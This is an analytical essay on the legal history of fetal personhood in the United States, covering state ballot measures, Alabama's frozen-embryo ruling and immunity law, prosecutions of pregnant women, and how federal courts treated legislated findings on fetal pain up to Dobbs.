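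Members of Congress have proposed national personhood measures since January 1973, when Representative Lawrence Hogan of Maryland introduced a constitutional amendment within days of *Roe*. It would have barred any state from depriving a human being of life without due process "from the moment of conception". None of the many later proposals has passed either house. The anti-abortion amendment that came to a final vote in the Senate, in June 1983, would have established only that the Constitution secures no right to abortion, without defining a person. It received 49 votes, well short of the two-thirds required.

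The bill conservatives have reintroduced most often since then is the Life at Conception Act, which resembles the Human Life Bill that senators held hearings on in 1981. The act would declare that every member of the human species has the Fourteenth Amendment's right to life from fertilization. It also states that it does not authorize prosecuting a woman for the death of her unborn child.

### Six votes on personhood

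Activists in several states took the definition directly to voters. The table gives the measures and their results.

| Year | State and measure | Main wording | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Colorado, Amendment 48 | "Person" includes any human being from fertilization | 26.8% | 73.2% |
| 2010 | Colorado, Amendment 62 | "Person" includes every human being from the start of biological development | 29.5% | 70.5% |
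| 2011 | Mississippi, Initiative 26 | "Person" includes every human being from fertilization, cloning or the equivalent | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| 2014 | Colorado, Amendment 67 | "Person" and "child" include unborn human beings in the criminal code and the wrongful death act | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| 2014 | North Dakota, Measure 1 | The state must protect the right to life of every human being "at any stage of development" | 35.9% | 64.1% |
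| 2018 | Alabama, Amendment 2 | State policy is to support "the sanctity of unborn life" and the rights of unborn children | 59.0% | 41.0% |

The most telling defeat was in Mississippi, where voters on the same day elected a Republican governor, Phil Bryant, who had campaigned for the initiative. Bryant won 61 percent of the vote, so at least one in four of his voters must not have supported the initiative. Opponents had asked throughout the campaign how the definition would affect IVF, contraceptives that might stop an embryo from implanting, the treatment of miscarriage and ectopic pregnancy, and women pregnant by rape. The text contained no answers. Haley Barbour, the outgoing Republican governor, said publicly that he was worried about ectopic pregnancies and IVF, but then voted yes.

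In North Dakota, fertility doctors warned that they might have to stop offering IVF, and other opponents argued that the amendment's phrase "any stage of development" could override a dying patient's instructions to withdraw treatment. Supporters called these fears exaggerated. But the amendment was only one sentence long and contained nothing they could cite to answer the objections, and a conservative voter who wanted to restrict abortion could reasonably doubt that the amendment was the right way to do it.

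The anti-abortion movement was also divided. James Bopp, the longtime general counsel of the National Right to Life Committee, had warned against such measures while *Roe* stood, because a court challenge would probably lead the justices to reaffirm it. Election returns don't show why people voted as they did, so nobody can say how many votes the measures lost because of this division.

The yes vote on Colorado's personhood measures rose from 27 percent to 35 percent in 2014. Sponsors had narrowed the 2014 measure to criminal and wrongful death law and campaigned on the case of Heather Surovik, who lost a pregnancy at eight months when a drunk driver hit her car. The measure still lost by almost thirty points.

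Alabama's amendment passed because it was, or seemed, more modest. It declared a policy without defining "person" or "child" or saying when life begins, and it added that the state constitution protects no right to abortion. It had no immediate effect because *Roe* was still in force, but a little over five years later it affected the outcome of a case about IVF.

In 2022, Montana's legislators put a variation on these measures to a referendum. It would have declared any infant born alive, at any stage of development, a legal person and required doctors to take steps to preserve its life. Doctors objected that they would have to take dying newborns from their parents' arms for useless treatment, and almost 53 percent of voters rejected the measure. Newborns were already widely regarded as persons, so the voters' objection seems to have been to the treatment requirement.

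### Frozen embryos in Alabama

In December 2020 a patient at a hospital in Mobile walked through an unsecured door into the fertility clinic in the same building and took several frozen embryos out of storage. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the embryos fell to the floor and died. Three couples sued the clinic and the hospital under Alabama's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act, an 1872 law that lets parents seek punitive damages for the death of a "minor child". The trial judge dismissed those claims because he did not regard a frozen embryo as a child or a person.

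On February 16, 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court reversed that decision in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine*. Justice Jay Mitchell's main opinion noted that the 1872 act does not define "child", but that the court had ruled in 2011 and 2012 that the word covers an unborn child at any stage, viable or not. The clinic did not ask the court to reconsider those rulings, so the only question left was whether to exempt embryos outside the womb. Mitchell found no such exemption in the text.

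He thought the text was clear, but added that if the word were ambiguous, the 2018 amendment would require judges to read it in favor of unborn life. This fallback argument gave legal force to a declaration that did not mention IVF when voters approved it.

The clinic also argued that wrongful death law should cover only those whom homicide law covers. Mitchell answered that it must cover at least those but can cover others, and he left open whether destroying a frozen embryo could be a crime. When the clinic warned that a ruling against it would make IVF much more expensive, he replied that such arguments "belong before the Legislature, not this Court". The opinion does not discuss whether an embryo can feel anything, and its reasoning does not depend on the answer.

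Justice Greg Cook dissented. He thought that the public in 1872 did not understand "minor child" to include the unborn, and that a 2018 amendment could not change what the words meant when they were passed. His historical objection is serious, but the parties had not raised it, and it would also have undone the 2011 ruling. He also predicted a sharp reduction in IVF. Crockin and Nardi, two lawyers for the fertility doctors' professional society, stress this prediction in *Alabama Supreme Court Rules Frozen Embryos are "Unborn Children"*. The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) counts the vote as 7 to 2 and the decision as the first in the country to treat frozen embryos as children under a wrongful death law.

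Chief Justice Tom Parker agreed with the result and wrote separately on the word "sanctity", tracing it to the belief that human beings bear God's image from conception. Duan (2026), in *The Jurisprudence of Proclamation*, reads the whole ruling as an attempt to replace a legal tradition of public reasoning and accommodation with another source of authority. That describes Parker's opinion well but is less fair to Mitchell's, which relies on dictionaries and on precedents that the losing side had accepted.

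The couples' contracts were somewhat at odds with their claim. One couple had chosen to have the clinic destroy any embryos still frozen after five years, another had agreed to donate theirs to research that would destroy them, and the third had allowed research on abnormal embryos before the clinic discarded them. Mitchell noted that the clinic might use these terms in its defense and left that question to the trial judge.

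Three large IVF providers in the state paused treatment, according to Alabama Public Radio (2024). They had good reason, because the court had exposed them to punitive damages for any lost embryo, and IVF routinely involves losing some. Patients partway through a cycle had to wait or go elsewhere. The legislature had a large Republican majority and had passed a near-total abortion ban five years earlier, but it came under intense public pressure, and a senator introduced a bill to address the problem on February 27.

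The Alabama Legislature responded with an immunity law, *Ala. Code § 6-5-810* (2024), which bars any lawsuit or prosecution "for the damage to or death of an embryo" against anyone providing or receiving IVF services. Makers of IVF goods, such as the fluid in which embryos grow, can still face civil suits, but damages cannot exceed the price of the affected cycle. The 19th (2024) reports that the House passed the bill 81 to 12 and the Senate passed it 29 to 1. Terri Collins, who sponsored the bill in the House, had also sponsored the 2019 abortion ban. Governor Kay Ivey signed the bill on March 6, 19 days after the ruling, and clinics reopened soon afterward.

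Alabama lawmakers had avoided the question of what an embryo is, Chandler (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Under the court's reading of the 1872 act, an embryo in Alabama is still a "minor child," but its parents cannot sue the clinic that destroys it. As introduced, the Alabama Legislature's *SB159* (2024) would have expired on April 1, 2025. Legislators removed that clause before passage, so the law does not require them to return to the question.

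Neither side was satisfied with the law. The anti-abortion group Live Action quotes a complaint that it gives "complete legal permission to destroy" embryos, even against the parents' wishes. This reading of the text seems accurate, since the immunity has no exception for deliberate acts. The Mobile clinic and hospital objected in a joint statement, which mentioned the embryos already in storage, that the law did not go far enough. The immunity also did not cover cases already in court on March 6, so it could not end the suits against the clinic and hospital.

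Couples asked a judge to strike down the immunity law, according to ABC News' *Couples ask judge to find Alabama law that provides legal immunity*. In October 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal. The LePages and the Fondes then dropped their suit, and the remaining couple dropped theirs in December. The cases behind the country's most famous personhood ruling thus ended without a trial or damages. The ruling's one large effect was a shutdown, which the legislature reversed in under three weeks.

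### Arrests and hospital decisions

People on both sides of the issue attribute many other events to personhood law, but the connection is harder to trace. Activists often cite the case of Christine Taylor, a pregnant 22-year-old in Iowa who fell down the stairs at home and went to the hospital to have herself and the fetus checked. Neither was hurt. According to Pregnancy Justice (2023), a legal group that defends pregnant women, she told hospital staff she had earlier considered an abortion, and they reported her to the police, who arrested her for attempted feticide. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

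Lynn Paltrow, the founder of what is now Pregnancy Justice, and the sociologist Jeanne Flavin published the first large study of such cases in 2013. They found 413 arrests, detentions and forced medical interventions between 1973 and 2005 in which the woman's pregnancy was a necessary element. Pregnancy Justice later counted 1,396 arrests from 2006 until the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in June 2022, and 412 prosecutions in the two years after that, nearly half of them in Alabama.

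These counts include only cases that researchers could find in court files, police records and news reports. They can't show a trend, because the group changed its search methods between studies and looked harder after 2022. The group also opposes such prosecutions, although the records behind its totals are mostly public. The large majority of the recent cases were brought under laws on child abuse, neglect or endangerment and involve allegations of drug use during pregnancy. Only a handful involve an allegation about abortion.

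Alabama shows how personhood can lead to such charges. In 2006 the legislature made it a crime to expose a child to an environment in which people make or use illegal drugs, with home methamphetamine laboratories in mind. Prosecutors began to charge women whose newborns tested positive for drugs, and in *Ex parte Ankrom* (2013) the state's Supreme Court approved, ruling that "child" includes an unborn child. The legislature had not voted on whether the law should apply to pregnancy. Judges extended it by reading "child" broadly, much as they later did in *LePage*.

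An explicit exemption does not always prevent charges. Alabama's homicide law covers the unborn but forbids prosecuting a woman over her own unborn child. In 2019 a grand jury nevertheless indicted Marshae Jones for manslaughter after another woman shot her in the stomach and her fetus died, on the theory that Jones had started the fight. The district attorney dropped the case within days of the national outcry.

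Other well-known cases have a looser connection to personhood. Laura Portuondo's *What Personhood Means* (2026), a *Michigan Law Review* review of the historian Mary Ziegler's book *Personhood*, cites the case of Brittany Watts, whom Ohio police arrested for abuse of a corpse after she miscarried at home in 2023. Portuondo holds that this happened only because a hospital feared the state's abortion law and delayed treating her. If so, the cause was the abortion law. The charge itself concerned how Watts had handled the remains, and a grand jury declined to indict her.

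A Georgia case involved the state's LIFE Act more directly. In February 2025 doctors declared Adriana Smith, a nurse about nine weeks pregnant, brain-dead. Her mother said the hospital told the family that state law did not allow it to withdraw life support. The hospital said only that it followed Georgia's abortion laws and other applicable laws. The state attorney general's office then said the act did not require the hospital to keep Smith on life support, because withdrawing it is not an action intended to end a pregnancy. But Ed Setzler, the act's sponsor, defended the hospital. Doctors delivered a very premature boy in June and withdrew life support a few days later.

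No court ruled on whether the hospital had read the law correctly, and the attorney general and the sponsor disagreed about it. The case shows how an unclear law affected cautious doctors. A woman who could feel nothing, and a fetus that almost certainly could feel nothing at first, remained on machines for about four months, and pain played no part in the decision to keep them there.

Portuondo also cites ProPublica's reporting on women who died after delayed or inadequate care in states with abortion bans, including Amber Thurman in Georgia. State experts who review maternal deaths judged hers preventable. Reviewing medical records case by case is a strong method, but the records do not show why the doctors waited to operate. Georgia's abortion ban, which threatens doctors with prison, is more likely to have influenced them than the definition of a natural person, though legislators passed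 the two together.

### What supporters answer

Supporters of personhood measures argue from equality that a human being's right to life should not depend on size, age, location or ability. They hold that any other line, including viability or the capacity for pain, excludes someone for a trait she will soon outgrow. The legal philosophers John Finnis and Robert George (2022) add that the common law already treated unborn children as persons when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868. Others dispute this history, partly because the common law did not treat killing a fetus as homicide unless it was born alive before dying. The *LePage* majority answered that this was only a rule of proof, from a time when doctors could rarely show what had killed a fetus.

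Supporters reply that most personhood laws expressly protect the woman from prosecution, as the Unborn Victims of Violence Act does, and that miscarriage is not a crime anywhere. They say Thurman died because doctors misread a law that allowed the operation, since her pregnancy had already ended. The *LePage* majority made a similar argument about ectopic pregnancy. It reasoned that an embryo in a fallopian tube cannot survive and may kill the woman, so no plaintiff could show that removing it breached a duty or caused a death that would not have happened anyway.

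This last point is sound, and the one about Thurman may be too. But a law that doctors, prosecutors and hospital lawyers repeatedly misread does harm that its drafters could reduce by writing more precisely. On drug use during pregnancy, supporters argue that the state is protecting a child who will be born with damage from it. Medical societies reply that fear of arrest keeps women away from prenatal care.

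In the Mobile lawsuits, the trial judge had also dismissed the couples' negligence claims, because Alabama law provides no compensation for the value of a human life and allows damages for grief only when the plaintiff was in physical danger. That would have left two of the three couples with no claim for the loss of their embryos. Their only remaining route to court was to have the embryos treated as children. A narrower statute on the negligent loss of embryos could have given them the same remedy, but Alabama had none, and the immunity law has since closed the route these couples used to later parents.

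### New bills and the 2026 votes

The Alabama IVF shutdown changed how Republicans talked about personhood. More than 120 House members had co-sponsored the Life at Conception Act, whose House version had no exception for IVF. Michelle Steel, a California Republican who had used IVF, withdrew her co-sponsorship in March 2024, but colleagues reintroduced the bill in January 2025.

Louisiana's legislators kept their 1986 definition but softened its legal consequences. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 116 (SB 156)* (2025) sets out the changes. The parties to a dispute must follow their IVF agreement before going to court, where the standard had been the embryo's best interest. Doctors, clinics and suppliers gain criminal immunity for acts related to IVF. A patient can now donate an embryo to any person, not only to a married couple. Governor Jeff Landry let the act become law without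 his signature. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 9:123*, an embryo still "exists as a juridical person" that can sue. Louisiana's law is now much like Alabama's, giving embryos a strong formal status and the people who handle them broad protection.

Bills that define unborn children as persons for tax or child support have done better than bills that do so for homicide law. In 2025 Kansas legislators overrode a veto by Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, to let courts order child support from conception. In North Dakota the same year, the House voted 77 to 16 against a bill that would have extended the murder law to abortion and exposed women who have abortions to prosecution. Activists who call themselves abolitionists have promoted similar bills in Georgia, Oklahoma and South Carolina, but most anti-abortion organizations oppose the bills.

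Voters in four states decided abortion measures in November 2026. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) reports that Nevada and Virginia added abortion rights to their constitutions, and that Missouri rejected an amendment to ban abortion with few exceptions. State Senator Adam Schnelting, who sponsored the Missouri amendment, had said it fit the state's values better than the protection for abortion rights that voters narrowly approved in 2024, according to The Pulse of NH's *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'* (2026).

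Idaho voters, by contrast, rejected an initiative to legalize abortion until viability. Guido (2026), in *Idaho voters reject abortion rights measure*, reported 56 percent against in an early count. Opponents argued that the state should protect the unborn and that the ban's exceptions were sufficient. Even so, Ryan Byrne (2026), in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*, found from unofficial returns that the abortion rights side outpolled the Democratic candidate in all four states.

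None of these measures put the definition of a person to voters, so the results are only indirect evidence about personhood. They do suggest that, as in 2011, many people who vote for anti-abortion candidates still do not support everything those candidates propose.

### Whether personhood has fixed consequences

Most participants in the debate assume that recognizing a fetus as a person would settle the abortion question. Heipt and Littell write that a pregnant woman would then control no part of her life. The Supreme Court likewise said in *Roe* that the case for abortion rights "collapses" if the fetus is a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. Portuondo argues that this assumption is wrong under existing constitutional law, because constitutional persons are not entitled to much.

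Portuondo begins with the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the Supreme Court has long held restrains governments, not private individuals. Her main example is Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old whose father beat him until he had permanent brain damage. Wisconsin officials had received repeated reports of abuse and failed to act, and in 1989 the Court held that they had not violated the boy's rights. Portuondo reasons that if the state owed Joshua, who was undoubtedly a person, no protection from his father, it would owe a fetus none from a private doctor.

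Personhood advocates reply that a state denies the unborn the equal protection of its laws when it punishes the killing of everyone except them. Portuondo answers that courts scrutinize unequal treatment closely only for a few groups, defined by traits such as race and sex. Any other distinction needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and protecting a pregnant woman's health would be such a purpose. Even for a protected group, a challenger must show that legislators acted because of the harm to that group and not merely in spite of it. Women have lost cases about pregnancy under these rules, and she sees no principled reason why fetuses should win under them.

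Her due process argument is convincing, but her equality argument is less so. In DeShaney itself, the Court noted that a state may not selectively deny its protective services to disfavored minorities. If a state repealed its murder law for victims over 80, it is hard to imagine a judge calling the repeal rational, even though age is not a specially protected trait. A court that accepted the fetus as a person would likewise be inclined to reject a murder law that excluded fetuses.

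The best reply, which Portuondo also makes, is that pregnancy is physically unlike any other relation between two people, and the Court already lets states treat it differently. But then the outcome depends on how judges weigh the woman's claim against the fetus's, and calling the fetus a person does not settle that. Portuondo concedes that judges might bend the rules for fetuses, as she thinks they have for religious plaintiffs.

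Her thesis covers only the Constitution, and state statutes work differently. In Alabama no constitutional right was at stake. Judges interpreted "child" to include embryos in a law that already carried penalties, which immediately applied to clinics that no legislator had considered. Legislators in Georgia and Louisiana specified many of the consequences themselves and withheld others. Personhood therefore has effects, but they depend on which existing laws use the redefined word and on whether anyone has checked those laws first. Pregnancy Justice's *Fetal Personhood* (2024) takes this approach to IVF, considering wrongful death, homicide and general personhood laws separately.

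Portuondo also draws on Ziegler's history to explain why advocates have seldom supplied the details. People in the movement have disagreed about contraception, exceptions to bans and the punishment of women, and leaving the ideal undefined let them work together. She recommends that opponents insist on specifics. The ballot results give her some support. Mississippi voters rejected personhood after hearing months of specific questions about IVF and ectopic pregnancy, while Alabama voters approved a general declaration about the sanctity of life.

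## What courts did with legislated claims about pain and life

Between 1986 and 2022, federal judges reviewed several laws in which legislators had declared when life begins or when a fetus can feel pain. They nearly always decided the cases on other grounds. None of the appellate courts in the cases below ruled that a fetal pain finding was true or false. At least two trial judges accepted evidence of fetal pain, in New York in 2004 and in Arizona in 2012, but in both cases the doctors challenging the law had offered no evidence against it.

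### Stevens on the capacity to feel pain

Justice John Paul Stevens linked fetal pain to the state's interest in the fetus in *Thornburgh v. American College of Obstetricians & Gynecologists* (1986), 24 years before Nebraska's ban. In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against parts of a Pennsylvania law, including a requirement that doctors give abortion patients certain information. Stevens joined the majority and wrote separately to answer Justice Byron White's claim that the state's interest in a fetus is equally strong from conception to birth.

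In his *Thornburgh* concurrence, Stevens granted that there was a powerful theological argument for White's view, but said that courts could weigh only secular interests. He thought it obvious that the secular interest grows day by day with the fetus's "capacity to feel pain, to experience pleasure, to survive, and to react" to its surroundings. The capacity for pain and pleasure is close to the definition of sentience, a word Stevens also used when he contrasted a newly fertilized egg with a "fully sentient fetus on the eve of birth".

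He cited no medical research, and pain was not at issue in the case. His argument required only the premise that a fetus near birth can feel things that a fertilized egg cannot. A defender of a pain-capable ban could still quote him, because he treated pain as a proper secular reason for protecting a fetus. But he described a gradual increase with no threshold, listed pain with three other capacities, and left the decision to the woman.

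### Missouri's preamble

Missouri's 1986 abortion act opened with the finding that "the life of each human being begins at conception", the words John East's Senate subcommittee had approved for the Human Life Bill. The act also required judges to interpret every Missouri law so that unborn children had the same rights as other persons, as far as the Constitution and Supreme Court rulings allowed.

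A federal appeals court struck down this preamble, relying on the Supreme Court's 1983 statement that a state may not adopt one theory of when life begins to justify regulating abortion. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989), the Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five justices on this point, said the 1983 statement meant only that a state could not use such a theory to justify a regulation that was otherwise invalid. He wrote that the preamble regulated nothing by itself and could be read as a value judgment favoring childbirth over abortion, which states were free to make.

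Missouri's legislators had presented the sentence as a finding, but the Court treated it as an expression of values, without relying on science or asking whether it was true. This approach had some appeal. While the case was pending, an essay in The New York Review of Books argued that neither scientific evidence nor legal research could settle whether a fetus is a person from conception, which made it an exceptionally poor question for any court.

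Stevens dissented on the preamble, which he thought had no secular purpose and endorsed a religious doctrine about conception. He also returned to the subject of pain, reasoning that the state can have no interest in sparing a fertilized egg pain or anguish it cannot feel, but that such an interest is valid for a developed fetus. This is the clearest statement by any justice of that period that the capacity to suffer matters legally, and he made it while arguing against a law that protected embryos from conception onward.

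Rehnquist had said courts could wait to consider what the preamble meant until someone applied it to restrict the doctors in some concrete way. Missouri's Supreme Court soon applied it to other people, relying on it in 1992 to treat an unborn child as a person under the manslaughter law, and in 1995 to allow a wrongful death suit over a fetus that was not yet viable. As in Alabama's *LePage* case, a declaration that seemed to have no legal effect acquired one when judges used it to interpret other statutes.

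### Congress and medical uncertainty

The modern argument for deferring to legislators on medical facts comes mainly from the litigation over "partial-birth" abortion. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's ban on the method because it had no exception for the woman's health. The dissenters complained that the Court should have deferred to the legislature, but the majority did not discuss deference. Three years later Congress passed its own ban, also without a health exception, and included findings that the method was never medically necessary.

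In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld the federal ban, five to four. Doctors disagreed about whether the banned method was sometimes safer for the woman. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that legislators have "wide discretion" to act while doctors and scientists disagree. Doctors could still use other methods, and a woman with a particular medical condition could bring a narrower challenge later. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that trial judges had heard the medical witnesses and found the method safer for some women.

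The majority checked some of what Congress had declared. Cohen and Sayeed point out that it called "uncritical deference" to the findings inappropriate and said that courts keep an independent duty to review facts when constitutional rights are at stake. It also acknowledged that some of the act's statements were wrong, including a claim that no medical school taught the method. The majority still upheld the law, because it asked only whether the medical question was uncertain and did not decide which side was right.

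Congress had also called fetal pain "a medical fact". In the New York trial, Judge Richard Casey found Kanwaljeet Anand's unrebutted testimony on fetal pain credible, but he struck down the ban anyway because it lacked a health exception.

Lawyers later disagreed about the role of pain in the Supreme Court's decision. The Ohio Attorney General (2013) and other states claimed in a brief that the Court had upheld the ban in deference to Congress's findings that it protected against fetal pain. Cohen and Sayeed wrote that the Court upheld it without discussing fetal pain. They are right about the opinion, in which Kennedy relied on respect for fetal life, the reputation of the medical profession, and the need to separate abortion from infanticide. The states had better support when they cited *Gonzales* for the general rule on medical uncertainty.

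### The trial judge who accepted the finding

Arizona's ban on abortion from 20 weeks of gestation gave judges their best opportunity to examine a fetal pain finding. Legislators also cited the risk that late abortion poses to women. Three doctors sued on July 12, 2012, three weeks before the ban was due to take effect. Judge James Teilborg held one hearing and ruled for the state on July 30.

In *Isaacson v. Horne* (2012), the US District Court for the District of Arizona accepted the legislature's claim that a fetus can feel pain by 20 weeks of gestation. The court found that pain sensors develop in the face by 7 weeks and all over the body by 20. It added that a needle raises the fetus's stress hormones, heart rate and blood pressure, and that anesthesia reduces these responses. It called the state's evidence "uncontradicted and credible".

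Everything on this list is evidence of nociception rather than felt pain. Teilborg did not discuss the cortex or the thalamus, the parts of the pathway specialists mostly argue about. He had little reason to, because the doctors considered viability decisive and had not contested the evidence on pain. He also noted that the record contained no indication that a fetus receives anesthesia before an abortion, which is a better argument for requiring anesthesia than for a ban.

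Teilborg still had to explain how Arizona could restrict abortion before viability, which *Casey* seemed to rule out. He decided that the law regulated abortion rather than prohibiting it, because women could have abortions before 20 weeks and in medical emergencies. In his view, it only required a few women to decide sooner. He held that preventing fetal pain and protecting women's health were legitimate reasons for the limit.

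### The appeal and the viability line

The Ninth Circuit blocked the law the day before it was due to take effect, and reversed Teilborg's ruling in *Isaacson v. Horne* (2013). Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that a law forbidding a woman to choose abortion after a certain point in pregnancy is a prohibition, even if it lets doctors make exceptions in an emergency. A state could not prohibit abortion before viability, whatever its reasons. Because both sides agreed that no fetus is viable at 20 weeks of gestation, that rule decided the case.

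Berzon expressly declined to say which experts were right about fetal pain, whether the record supported Teilborg's findings, or how much deference the legislature's findings deserved. She would have been troubled by his procedure if the facts had mattered, because he had turned a preliminary hearing into a full trial without giving notice. One of the defendants had objected in advance that there was no time to assemble the data. Berzon accepted that medical uncertainty lets a legislature regulate how doctors perform abortions, as *Gonzales* had held, but she did not accept that it lets a legislature do what the Constitution forbids.

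The judges did not test the fact about viability that decided the case either, because Arizona had conceded it. Viability is less settled than the concession implies. Cohen and Sayeed report that doctors in the United States and Britain rarely resuscitated babies born before 23 weeks of gestation, while Dutch doctors usually did not resuscitate those born before 25 weeks and Japanese doctors resuscitated more babies born after 22 weeks. These thresholds reflect judgments about disability and resources as well as biology.

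Courts had nevertheless prevented legislatures from setting the point of viability by statute. Berzon cited *Colautti*, which left the judgment to each woman's doctor, and a 1996 ruling by another appeals court against a Utah law that in effect presumed every fetus viable after 20 weeks. Judges did not let a legislature declare a fact that was decisive under the Supreme Court's precedents. They never had to decide whether a legislature could declare fetal pain, because under those precedents pain could not justify a ban.

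Verdict's 2013 commentary *The Significance of the New “Pain Capable Abortion” Laws* argues that viability and the capacity for pain are very different lines, even though they may be only two weeks apart. It describes viability as the point at which a woman can end her pregnancy without the fetus having to die. That point depends on medical technology and on the relation between the two bodies, whereas the capacity for pain concerns only the fetus. If this is right, even conclusive proof of pain at 20 weeks would not have answered Berzon's question.

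Glenn Cohen and Sayeed had argued that such bans were unconstitutional, but Cohen (2013), in *9th Circuit Strikes Down Arizona 20 Week Fetal Pain Abortion Ban*, still complained that a reader of Berzon's opinion would scarcely know fetal pain was at issue. He thought the opinion was strong only because she ignored the new and difficult claim in the case, that an interest other than preserving fetal life could justify a ban before viability. His criticism of her explanation is reasonable, though a lower court had good grounds for applying *Casey* as written. Under *Casey*, the state's "interests", in the plural, are not strong enough to support a prohibition before viability.

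### Kleinfeld's concurrence

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld reluctantly agreed with the result. He wrote that Arizona had presented substantial medical evidence for its legislature's claim that a fetus feels pain at 20 weeks, and that the "very undeveloped record" gave him no basis for rejecting it. Medical organizations supporting the doctors disputed the evidence. Kleinfeld did not rule that the claim was true, but he cited *Gonzales* for the legislature's freedom to act under uncertainty.

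Kleinfeld still concluded that pain could not justify the ban. If Arizona wanted to spare the fetus pain, it could require doctors to anesthetize it, much as the state anesthetized prisoners before executing them. In *Gonzales*, the Supreme Court had left other late abortion methods legal, even though Kleinfeld described the banned method as extremely painful to the fetus.

Cohen and Sayeed made a related argument in 2011, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A woman wakes to find a violinist attached to her body, and he will die if she disconnects him within nine months. Thomson thought that the woman may disconnect him, even though he is a person. Cohen and Sayeed then supposed that disconnecting him would also hurt him badly. They expected most people to think that the woman still had the right, but that the state might require her to use a painless method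 if one existed. This will not persuade readers who reject Thomson's conclusion, perhaps because a woman usually bears some responsibility for her pregnancy. But the variation separates the reasons for relieving pain from the reasons for forbidding the act.

Arizona appealed, asking the Supreme Court, among other questions, whether the Ninth Circuit should have recognized an interest in preventing "documented fetal pain". The justices refused to hear the case on January 13, 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Isaacson*. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so the question remained open outside the Ninth Circuit's western states.

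### McCormack v. Herzog

Idaho's Pain-Capable Unborn Child Protection Act came before the same court after a prosecution. Police arrested Jennie McCormack in 2011 after she ended a pregnancy with abortion pills, according to WGBH's *Idaho's abortion ban is unconstitutional, federal court says* (2015). She may have been about twice as far along as the nine-week limit then recommended for the drug. The criminal case was dismissed, and she sued.

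The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that McCormack had no standing to challenge Idaho's pain-capable ban. But her lawyer, Richard Hearn, was a physician who intended to provide abortions before viability, and he joined the case as a party. The court later ruled that he had standing, according to Justia's summary of *McCormack v. Herzog* (2015). The judges struck down the ban because it "categorically bans some abortions before viability", as JURIST's *Federal appeals court strikes down Idaho abortion laws* (2015) reports. They also struck down a requirement that second-trimester abortions take place in a hospital, ruling it an undue burden.

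Idaho counted its 20 weeks from fertilization, whereas the Ninth Circuit had described the limit in *Isaacson* as 20 weeks of gestation. The two-week difference did not affect the outcome, because even 22 weeks of gestation is usually before viability. The outcome also did not depend on whether Idaho's findings on pain were true.

### Mississippi and *Dobbs*

In 2018 Mississippi banned most abortions after 15 weeks of gestation. The only clinic in the state sued, and Judge Carlton Reeves limited the evidence to whether a fetus is viable at 15 weeks. The state could not claim that it is. Mississippi offered testimony on fetal pain from Maureen Condic, the neurobiologist who had testified to Congress in 2013, but Reeves excluded it as irrelevant and struck down the law.

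A federal appeals court affirmed Reeves's decision in December 2019, including the limit on evidence. Judge James Ho agreed that the Supreme Court's precedents required this result, but he objected to how Reeves had handled the evidence. Ho argued that courts let condemned murderers gather evidence about the pain of execution, so they should be at least as willing to hear evidence about the pain of a fetus. Kleinfeld had used the same comparison in 2013 to suggest anesthesia, but Ho used it to argue for a hearing, where the clinic could have cross-examined Condic and called its own experts. Reeves's ruling followed the precedents, but as a result no judge tested Condic's claims before the case reached the Supreme Court.

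When the justices heard argument in December 2021, Mississippi's lawyer mentioned new knowledge about fetal pain as one reason to reconsider *Roe*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that only a small minority of doctors believed that fetuses feel pain before 24 or 25 weeks. She added that many brain-dead people's feet recoil when touched, so a fetus's response to a stimulus does not prove sensation. She was distinguishing nociception from pain, which Teilborg had not done, but her remarks had no legal force and the Court's opinion did not address the point.

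*Dobbs* (2022) upheld the Mississippi law by six votes to three, with five justices voting to overrule *Roe* and *Casey*. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion put abortion laws under the rational basis test, the most lenient in constitutional law. It requires judges to uphold a law if legislators could rationally have thought that it would serve a legitimate interest. The interests Alito listed included respect for prenatal life at all stages, the integrity of the medical profession and "the mitigation of fetal pain".

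The majority did not say when a fetus can feel pain, or whether it can at 15 weeks. Alito's list treats preventing such pain as a proper aim for a government. That is a value judgment, which even doctors who think the pain impossible at that stage could accept. Whether a ban at a given week prevents any pain is a factual question, and the Court did not need to answer it because respect for prenatal life was enough to support the law.

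Alito also rejected proposals to make sentience, self-awareness or the ability to reason the test for who counts as a person, objecting that such tests would put the status of young children and some disabled people in doubt. His objection is strong against self-awareness and reasoning but much weaker against sentience, since young children can plainly feel pain. He said the Court took no position on whether or when prenatal life has the rights people have after birth.

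### Whether judges should test a legislature's facts

Supporters of deference argue that legislators often have to act before scientists agree. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination although some doctors disputed its value, and Kennedy cited that ruling in *Gonzales*. If judges had to resolve every medical dispute first, opponents could hold up a public health law by finding a dissenting expert. They also argue that voters can remove legislators who make bad judgments but cannot remove federal judges.

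Judges are not clearly better at establishing scientific facts either. Berzon cited the law professor Allison Orr Larsen, who found more than 100 Supreme Court opinions from a 15-year period with factual claims from sources that appeared in none of the briefs, so the parties had no chance to dispute them. When Teilborg weighed the evidence on fetal pain in his order, he did no better than Arizona's legislators had, because he saw only what the lawyers gave him.

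The objection is that a legislature can use uncertainty to justify almost anything. Legislators can choose their witnesses, as East did in 1981, and cite one dissenting specialist to show that experts disagree. If disagreement is enough to uphold the law, nobody has to show that the specialist is right. Cohen and Sayeed warned in 2011 that the Supreme Court might defer to Nebraska's findings "despite their poor factual foundations". They cited the legal scholar Tobin, who had reviewed the evidence for fetal pain at 20 weeks of gestation and found such claims questionable.

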